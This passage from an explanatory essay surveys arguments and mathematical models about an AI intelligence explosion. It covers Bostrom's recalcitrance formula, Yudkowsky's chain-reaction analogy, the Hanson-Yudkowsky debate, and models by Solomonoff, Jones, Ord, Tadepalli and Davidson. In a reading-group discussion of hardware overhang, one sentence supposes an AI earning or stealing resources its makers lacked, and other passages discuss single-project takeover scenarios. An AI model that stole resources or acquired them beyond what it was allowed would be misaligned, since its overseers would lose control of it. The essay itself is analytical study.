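All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters concern motivation, because people or machines might decide not to build successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not stop such research, for fear that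 another country would succeed first. The delay in Plan A, the scenario in which America and China jointly hold AI back, would be a temporary defeater of this kind.

His conclusion is also more modest than it sounds, because "soon afterwards" means within decades. The argument would succeed even if getting from human-level AI to superintelligence took half a century. He thinks "within years" is also a reasonable guess, but the premises don't establish it.

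The philosopher David Thorstad, who counts Good, Chalmers and Bostrom among the main defenders of the singularity hypothesis, disputes its assumption that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can slow down the whole process, that physical resources run out, and that exponentially more computing power has often brought only steady gains. He thinks the hypothesis therefore needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

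Computer chess illustrates his last point. According to Yudkowsky, exponentially more computing power raises a fixed chess program's rating only linearly. But he adds that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware, and that the mathematician John von Neumann achieved far more than other scientists though his brain was not even twice the usual size.

If Thorstad is right, there will be no sustained explosion, whether in one project or across the world, but a shorter burst could still happen. AI might compress ten years of progress into one and then slow down as ideas ran out. That would be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, but it would fall short of the hypothesis he attacks. A list of obstacles also can't show whether they outweigh the growing number and ability of AI researchers.

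More basically, intelligence may have a ceiling. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) points out that noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, which no extra intelligence can improve on. He and a colleague had proposed a general measure of intelligence based on how well an agent achieves goals across all possible environments, with more weight given to simpler ones. Scores on this measure also have a maximum, since they run from zero to one.

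Whether a score explodes can depend on the scale. Suppose a chess program's score $I$ rises steadily towards one. Rescaled as $1/(1-I)$, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the rescaled score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion. He also sees no good reason to think humans are near the top of the scale, so a ceiling would rule out infinite intelligence but not superintelligence.

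### How long each step takes

Some of the earliest arguments for a singularity are only about speed. If computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the design work, each doubling should take half as long as the one before. Speed would then become infinite after four years.

The argument assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. If making each new generation of chips also takes six months, the successive doublings take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, and then 9 months. Progress is still very fast, but it never becomes infinite because no doubling can take less than six months.

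Hutter separates this speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If the computers running a simulated society get faster and faster, and the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice nothing except that the world outside seems to slow down. Outside observers can follow the society's activity only in slow motion, and eventually can't tell it from noise. The speedup doesn't make anyone in the simulation cleverer. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants instead, the society might invent things faster, but Hutter doesn't think that larger groups reliably make more intelligent decisions.

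Given his distinction, faster computers need not lead to superhuman minds. The world could still change suddenly, because a society of ordinary minds that did a century of thinking in a year could transform everything outside it. That assumes thinking is what limits progress, and the writer Kevin Kelly objects that slower processes would soon delay it.

Bostrom combined effort and difficulty in one formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ improves equals the optimisation power $O$, meaning the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the recalcitrance $R$, meaning how hard it is to improve:

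$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. Intelligence is 1 at human level and 100 at superintelligence, and time is in years.

| Who does the work | How hard improvement is | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People, with constant effort ($O = 1$) | Constant ($R = 10$) | 990 years |
| The AI ($O = I$) | Constant ($R = 10$) | 46 years |
| The AI ($O = I$) | Rises with intelligence ($R = 10I$) | 990 years |
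| The AI ($O = I$) | Falls with intelligence ($R = 10/I$) | 9.9 years |
| The AI ($O = I$) | Very low throughout ($R = 0.1$) | 5.5 months |

In the third row, the AI does all the work and gets better at it, but rising difficulty cancels the whole advantage. Even the last row is slower than Bostrom's fast take-off, which lasts minutes to days. Covering the distance in one day would require a recalcitrance of about 0.0006, some 17,000 times lower than in the second row.

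The formula is true by definition, so Bostrom's conclusion depends on how he expects effort and recalcitrance to change. He thinks effort will rise as AI reaches human level and attracts money, then rise much faster after the "crossover", the point beyond which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. He also expects recalcitrance to stay steady or fall. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group discussion of his chapter, objects that promising technologies often attract more effort without coming to contribute as much to their own improvement as the rest of the world does. This objection casts doubt on the idea that a single project would soon reach crossover, but leaves open an explosion across the whole economy.

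Recalcitrance could be very low if there is an overhang, meaning that ample resources are already available when the last missing piece is found. *why we need friendly ai* (2014) gives the example of computing power that keeps getting cheaper while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove extremely difficult to find. By the time someone finds them, there is enough hardware to run more AIs than there are people, perhaps at thousands or millions of times human speed. Bostrom adds an overhang of content, since an AI that had just learned to read could quickly read the whole internet.

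The reading group replied that developers would use such resources on the way to human-level AI rather than save them for afterwards. This has largely proved right for content, since developers trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still well below human level at most things. Participants suggested that an AI might earn or steal resources its makers didn't have, but one participant noted that this applies better to nine men in a basement than to a large government project.

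A version of the hardware overhang remains, because a company that trains a human-level AI researcher can immediately run a huge number of copies of it, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. This sudden increase in the number of researchers would happen only once, so it could start an intelligence explosion but not sustain one.

### Thresholds and slightly worse versions

Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump concerns "returns on cognitive reinvestment", his term for how much more an AI improves when it uses its gains to improve itself further. He introduces the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The crucial number, $k$, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. A chain reaction grows if $k$ is above one and dies out if it is below one.

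In Fermi's pile, $k$ was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The level grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same $k$, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So a feedback loop's speed depends on both its strength and its generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. Yudkowsky expects an AI to have both a high $k$ and a short generation time, since it could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

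Yudkowsky's main evidence is the step from apelike ancestors to humans. Over about five million years, hominid brains grew roughly fourfold, and later improvements don't seem to have taken much longer than earlier ones. Evolution worked through random mutation and selection, and couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations. An AI could use each improvement to look for the next. Yudkowsky therefore expects progress to accelerate rapidly when researchers can make themselves smarter.

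The fossil record supports this only loosely. It counts against the idea that each step needs ten times as much effort as the one before, but not against difficulty that rises more gradually. Yudkowsky also concedes that selection for intelligence almost certainly became stronger over time, which could hide diminishing returns.

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano gave a different explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for science, technology or the ability to build up a culture. Once it began to favour those abilities, a fairly small change in the brain could have enormous practical results. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should pick up such gains as they become available rather than all at once.

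He argues more generally that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will probably exist first. Before there is AI that is excellent at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it but already valuable enough for companies to use widely. The world will therefore have changed a great deal by the time the excellent version arrives. If he is right, the explosion won't be sudden, and it will be harder for a single project to surprise everyone. He still expects an explosion, and even in his slow take-off, world output doubles in four years.

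The usual reply is that some things are nearly worthless until they are complete. A bridge that reaches nine-tenths of the way across a river carries no traffic, and a chain reaction with $k$ just below one dies out. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to behave similarly, either getting stuck without outside help or breaking through into a fast explosion, with perhaps only a narrow region in between.

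However, the chain reaction also fits Christiano's argument. If $k$ is 0.5, each improvement that people make leads to further improvements worth half as much, then a quarter, and so on, doubling its total effect. At 0.9 the total effect is ten times the original improvement, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times. An AI system that can't sustain its own progress could therefore still speed up its developers greatly, and they would see the effect growing as $k$ approached one. Similarly, each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher value, until the last pull, after which it kept rising.

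For several generations of models, AI systems have helped their developers without being able to continue the work alone, so the range between giving no help and working alone can't be very narrow. A sudden jump is still possible if one discovery takes $k$ directly from 0.5 to 2, for example. The main disagreement is about this possibility, and reasoning alone doesn't show how large such discoveries tend to be.

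### One project or the whole world

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was mainly about whether one project could outrun everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team and its AI start with resources tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in the AI's software architecture, and quickly pull ahead. Hanson expects something closer to the Industrial Revolution. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view, mechanical gears led to the steam engine and then to railways, and there was no single moment when industrialisation happened.

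In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then gives the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of his century unusually early and led a skilled team for years, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community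 of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A computer mouse helps engineers with a small part of their work and leaves their brains as they were, whereas a self-improving AI would change the thing that does the inventing. In the reading group's example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. A tool that did nearly all of their work would speed up the next improvement much more. So although Engelbart's failure is good evidence against explosive growth from tools that do a little of the work, it is weak evidence about AI that does almost all of it.

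Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads grow when early wins bring more resources, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when firms depend on one another for supplies. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added how different the competitors' designs are and how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself.

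They also disagreed about what intelligence mostly consists of. Hanson thought it was largely a vast amount of knowledge and was fond of Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about architecture to matter more. Language models lend some support to both views, since they depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge but acquire it through a fairly simple general method.

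In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson makes the related point that innovation is not very "lumpy". Most of it consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one, and he sees the same pattern in citations of academic papers. This makes it unlikely that one team will find a single insight worth more than everyone else's work. It doesn't rule out an exception, though, and a single exception would be enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

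In 2013 Yudkowsky framed the question as whether one group's improvements spread to others. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, partly because China could easily import knowledge from richer countries. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their useful genes never spread to the chimpanzee population. An intelligence explosion confined to one project is more likely if there are few AI projects, they publish little, and their systems are too different to exchange improvements. If the systems are similar enough to share discoveries, many projects could advance together.

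Hanson's objections therefore apply to a takeover by one project. He still expects growth that would be very fast by ordinary standards. Based on past economic growth, he expects an economy run on machine intelligence to double between once a month and once a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from how fast each man expects growth to be. Suppose one project is a month ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 6% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every week, about twenty times. Yudkowsky says he expects one project to win mostly because he expects such high returns. The calculation assumes the lead stays at one month, but the lead could shrink if discoveries leaked or rivals bought them. Yudkowsky had seen something like this in computer chess, where programs improved faster once programmers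 shared their code. He said this and Hanson's argument had moved him significantly towards taking the many-project version seriously.

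## Equations for research that speeds itself up

Bostrom's formula divides effort by difficulty, but nobody can use it to predict a date without specifying how both change as the machines improve. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and economists have proposed specific ways they might change and worked out the consequences. Their equations identify the few quantities that an intelligence explosion depends on, but don't settle whether one will happen.

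### Solomonoff's community of computer scientists

Ray Solomonoff, one of the scientists at the Dartmouth workshop, later published an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). It describes the growth of the computer science community itself. Milestones in the paper include a machine with about one person's problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science (milestone E), a machine that matches the whole computer science community (milestone F), and one many times more capable than that community (milestone G).

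Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computing. He expected that people could build ten thousand copies of the machine within about ten years of Milestone E. Training the first one would be expensive, but transferring its memory to the next would cost very little.

In his equations, $c$ is the size of the community, counting both people and machines. It starts at 1, when the community is only human. $x$ is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and it also starts at 1. $R$ is yearly spending on AI computers. At $R = 1$, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy machines equal to the human community.

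$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac$$

The left-hand equation describes spending on machines, which join the community. The right-hand equation describes how the community lowers the price of computing, at a rate proportional to its own size. Solomonoff assumed that the price halved every four years when only people did the research, which makes $A$ equal to $(\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.173. When the machines match the people, $c$ is 2 and the price halves every two years.

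Dividing one equation by the other gives $dx/dc = Ac/R$, so $x = 1 + A(c^2 - 1)/2R$. Putting this back into the left-hand equation leaves a single equation for the community:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

The $c^2$ term produces the infinity. A larger community brings down the price of computing faster, and cheaper computing makes the community grow faster. Once $c$ is large, its growth rate is almost proportional to $c^2$, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, which leads to a vertical asymptote.

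Solomonoff calculated that $c$ would reach infinity after 4.62 years if $R = 1$, 11.11 years if $R = 0.1$, and 21.51 years if $R = 0.01$. Integrating his equation directly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, but the differences are negligible. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays infinite $c$ by only about 17 years. Human researchers make computing ten times cheaper about every 13 years without help from AI, so a project with a tenth of the money is delayed by at most about 13 years.

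To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion that year and about $100 million forty years later. Someone who spent $10 million a year from 2025 would have $R = 0.1$ and reach the infinity around 2036. The table shows this case, calculated by direct integration.

| Years after the start | Size of the community ($c$) | Time for the price of computing to halve |
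|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (people only) | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 (machines match people) | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 10.99 | 1,000 | 1.5 days |
| 11.0 | Infinite | Zero |

The feedback has little effect in the first half of this period, so anyone watching for an explosion would have seen little evidence of one. If computing had kept getting cheaper only at the human pace, the same spending would have brought the community to 1.9 after 5.3 years instead of 2. By the eleventh year it would have reached just 4.3.

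Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite, writing that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as one approaches them. He was least confident that the price of computing would keep falling forever, since past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold, enough for Milestone G. He compared the result to presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all in one year.

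In an afterthought, he said he might have underestimated the price of a brain-sized machine by a factor of three to ten, though he thought closely linked machines would be more productive than he had assumed. A tenfold error in the price would move the infinity by only about ten years. The right-hand equation is a more serious weakness, because in it a community of constant size keeps halving the price every four years, however much progress it has already made. The equation also leaves out duplicated work, since doubling the number of researchers always exactly doubles the speed of progress.

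### The standard equation and the returns to research

Economists already had an equation that allows for both problems. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and recent writers on AI have borrowed it. From here on, $A$ stands for the level of technology, in this case the quality of AI software, and no longer for Solomonoff's constant. $L$ is research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher:

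$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Lambda ($\lambda$) describes how much the pace of progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling them increases the pace by only 41%, because they duplicate or hinder each other's work. Beta ($\beta$) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If $\beta$ is zero, a constant group of researchers improves the software by the same percentage every year, as Solomonoff assumed for hardware. If $\beta$ is 1, the group adds the same amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

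So when ideas get harder to find, people can keep up steady exponential progress only by continually adding researchers. In Jones's account, the world managed this because its population grew. Full automation of AI research would provide another source. Suppose the stock of chips stays the same, and software that is twice as good lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then proportional to $A$. Writing $L = kA$ and substituting gives

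$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta k^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and dividing by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This rate rises as the software improves only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which means the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are above 1. In a field that grows steadily, $r$ is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research input. Once AI does the research, each doubling of the software also doubles the number of researchers. The next doubling of software then comes sooner than the last if $r$ is above 1, and later if $r$ is below 1.

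The examples below use invented values and start from a first doubling that takes one year.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 32% longer | 47 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 4.7 years |

In the last row, the software would become infinitely good after 5.3 years. In the top row, the software never stops improving, but it improves steadily more slowly.

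How quickly progress would accelerate depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so it can't be worked out from their ratio, $r$, alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an example with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were both halved, $r$ would be the same, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

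A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while writers who use this equation usually assume that duplicated work keeps $\lambda$ at or below 1. The 17-month figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast.

The meaning of "r" varies between papers. Some authors use it for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, and others for the whole exponent, $1 + \lambda - \beta$. Both cross 1 at the same point, so either works as a test of whether progress accelerates, but otherwise they can differ a lot. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. They are equal when $\beta$ is 1, which is why they almost coincide in the example from Chan and colleagues.

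Jones's equation still makes the strong assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. The economist Phil Trammell, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), considers this implausible because only so many researchers can usefully work at once with today's tools.

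### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Under the standard equation with full automation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is a result of the equation's particular form, in which the rate of progress is a power of $A$. He allows the rate to be any function, $dA/dt = f(A)$. A small improvement $dA$ then takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, and adding up all the improvements from the starting level $A_0$ gives the time to reach infinity:

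$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this total is finite, there is a singularity at that time. The total is finite for $f(A) = A^2$. For $f(A) = A \log A$ it is infinite, so $A$ stays finite on every date, though its growth would still be overwhelming. $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential curve because its logarithm grows exponentially. The number of zeros in $A$ therefore doubles at regular intervals. If $A$ starts at 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 quadrillion.

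Ord suggests that such growth could come about if researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. He later found that Kurzweil, the person most associated with the singularity, had proposed the same equation in 2003, partly because it avoids infinity. Kurzweil therefore doubted that there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord concedes that if research is a continuous process, this kind of growth occurs only under a narrow range of conditions, since a little duplication or a slight rise in difficulty would prevent it. It becomes much more likely if improvements come in rounds.

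### Rounds and generation time

AI research proceeds in rounds. One system helps to design the next, which can't help design the one after until somebody has trained it. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound needs about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe the howl well. In AI development, a round can take seconds if the system only rewrites the software tools around a model, months if it has to train a new model, and decades if it has to invent a new way of making chips.

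Rounds of constant length can't produce a singularity, because only a finite number of them fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round takes a year, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average time per doubling falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, yet capability is still finite at the end of every year.

A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The computers that design ever faster computers meet this condition because their rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. If each round still doubles capability but none can take less than a month, the first five rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and all later ones last a month each. Capability is then 64 times its starting level at the end of the fourth year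 and about 260,000 times at the end of the fifth. After that it grows 4,096-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

The size of each improvement matters much less than one would expect. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum. Adding one point to $A$ in each generation is enough, provided the generations shorten fast enough. In one of his examples, the $n$th generation takes $1/n$ of a year and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. $A$ grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$ has no finite sum. In another, the $n$th generation takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year and adds only $1/n$ to $A$, yet $A$ reaches infinity in finite time.

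A different model, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), leads to a similar conclusion. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The result is a reproduction number for AI research, like Yudkowsky's $k$ for chain reactions. The number doesn't have to cross 1 at any particular level of AI ability. Even when it is above 1, the length of the development cycle limits how fast progress can build up once research labour is plentiful.

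Since training, testing and building things all take time, generation times almost certainly can't shrink towards zero. Ord therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while but never to become infinite. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. Rising growth rates alone wouldn't show that a singularity was coming. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would outpace every exponential but never become infinite.

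### The phases of an explosion

Ord describes a plausible explosion in four phases. At first people do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises, making progress faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, AI nears some upper limit and progress levels off.

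An invented example shows how these phases relate to the models with infinities. Each round of research improves AI by 50%. The first round takes twelve months and each later one is a tenth shorter, but no round can take less than a month. Without that minimum, the rounds would total exactly ten years, and AI would then become infinitely capable. The minimum changes nothing for the first 9.2 years, when AI becomes about 17,000 times as capable as at the start. Growth then settles at about 130-fold a year, and at ten years AI is roughly 650,000 times as capable as at the start. If every round had taken twelve months, the original human pace, it would be 58 times as capable.

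The model that predicts an infinity would thus have been accurate for more than nine years out of ten. This supports Sandberg's view that such a model can be useful until a factor it leaves out becomes dominant. It also means that arguments about the final infinity have little bearing on whether the preceding years would be dangerous.

An explosion could also stop well short of the limits of intelligence, because it ran out of suitable training data or exhausted what current chips and neural networks can do. But progress could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

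### Infinities that come from the yardstick

All these equations need a number for the ability of AI, and there is no agreed way to assign one. Chess ratings, for example, use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds rise exponentially. Thorstad's argument draws on the chess record, in which exponentially more computing power brings only steady gains in rating. Measured in odds, those gains look much less like diminishing returns.

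Switching between a quantity and its logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't create or remove a singularity. If a number grows without limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can create a singularity, as with Hutter's rescaled chess scores. If an AI system's accuracy on some type of task reaches 100% next June, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite at the same moment. Ord compares such cases to an infinity that appeared at the event horizon in the early mathematics of black holes. Physicists took decades to recognise that it was a product of the coordinates they were using.

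He has the same worry about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the task, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas. So extending a curve of time horizons to a vertical asymptote does not predict the date of superintelligence. A low infinity of this kind could also arrive without shortening the rounds of AI research, and a sustained explosion would need those rounds to get shorter.

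### Cheaper researchers and cleverer ones

The choice of what $A$ measures causes a related difficulty in the standard equation. It is easy to see why doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers if $A$ measures how efficiently AI runs, but the link is a guess if $A$ measures how capable AI is. Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains.

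The equation also treats research labour as one total, so enough weak researchers can replace any good one. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many different tasks.

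In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much useful work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Improvement on a task that is already automated counts as a gain in efficiency, because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a single task, though not across tasks, since research needs some of each task.

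Suppose AI becomes almost free to run but can do only 90% of the tasks. People then concentrate on the remaining tenth, which holds up everything else. If $\alpha$ is the automated share, total research output can't exceed human output alone multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, $\sigma$ is zero and the limit is ten times human output, the same answer as Amdahl's law gives. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. That would be enough for a spectacular burst of progress, but eventually ideas would become hard enough to find that growth slowed down again.

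In the opposite case, AI learns to do almost every task but never gets cheaper to run. A company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of another 9,000. Broader ability lets the company use those chips on more kinds of task, but total research effort can never exceed 10,000 researchers' worth. Because the number of AI researchers can't grow, it can't make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

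A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress. Let $\eta$ be the percentage by which efficiency rises when $A$ rises by 1%, and $\mu$ the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks falls. Both of these returns have to be above 1:

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

The smaller of the two determines what happens in the long run. AI never has to do every task, as long as the share that only humans can do shrinks quickly enough. This makes the theory easier to test, because people can measure the speed of automation long before full automation.

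Tadepalli puts the returns on efficiency at 1.07 and those on capability at 3.45. He estimates efficiency mainly from the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score on a science test. He estimates capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of human completion times across METR's tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

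He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, a finding he considers more robust. So a company's models could quickly master new kinds of research and still not set off an explosion, because they cost too much to run in large numbers.

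The capability estimate depends on how well the length of a task captures its difficulty. If people still have to make a few short but subtle decisions, such as which experiment is worth doing, the human-only share could shrink much more slowly than we would predict from time horizons. The model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips they need for experiments and for training new models, which are in short supply in *AI 2027* and slow OpenBrain down. Progress could stall for lack of chips even if both returns were above 1.

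### When chips and software improve together

AI could also improve chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in each field of research makes research in other fields more productive.

Two linked feedback loops can explode together even if each is too weak to explode alone. In a simplified example with invented numbers, AI does all the research on software and chips, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality times chip performance. The returns to research are 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, so either loop would fade out by itself. But when the number of researchers doubles, software quality gains 0.7 of a doubling and chip performance gains 0.5. Together these gains produce another 1.2 doublings in the number of researchers, so progress accelerates.

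Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

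In their non-technical article *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would only double the long-run growth rate, so the effect rises steeply near the threshold. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating one in ordinary goods production, because chips have historically shown much weaker diminishing returns than other technologies.

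Thirteen per cent is surprisingly low, and it depends on the assumption that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. With them, extra AI workers would contribute less and less, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough, much as in Tadepalli's capability condition. Davidson and colleagues also point out that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the infinity.

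*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* applies similar reasoning to organisations, arguing that if companies share their improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company's research is. This is closer to Hanson's picture of a whole economy speeding up than to Yudkowsky's single runaway project. It also means that someone watching each company separately could miss the start of an explosion.

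The six-year simulation can't include a minimum generation time, because by Ord's theorem it would then have no singularity. This omission matters most for the hardware loop, where one round can include building a chip factory.

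## How far collaboration among many researchers speeds progress

Most accounts of a fast take-off assume that a great many capable researchers working together will make rapid progress. In the standard equation, every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same factor, which depends on λ.

### How many artificial researchers there could be

Chan and colleagues estimated the size of a possible artificial workforce from the amount of text AI systems can write. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate around $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan's group treats as one researcher's working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of

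$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

researchers, or 20 million. A day's work might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The middle figure is close to the one in *AI 2027*, where the copies of Agent-4 do the work of 15 million people.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. If it needed a hundred times as much, the same chips could run only 200,000 AI researchers. The company would also have to stop serving its customers, because the estimate counts all the computing power the company has for running models.

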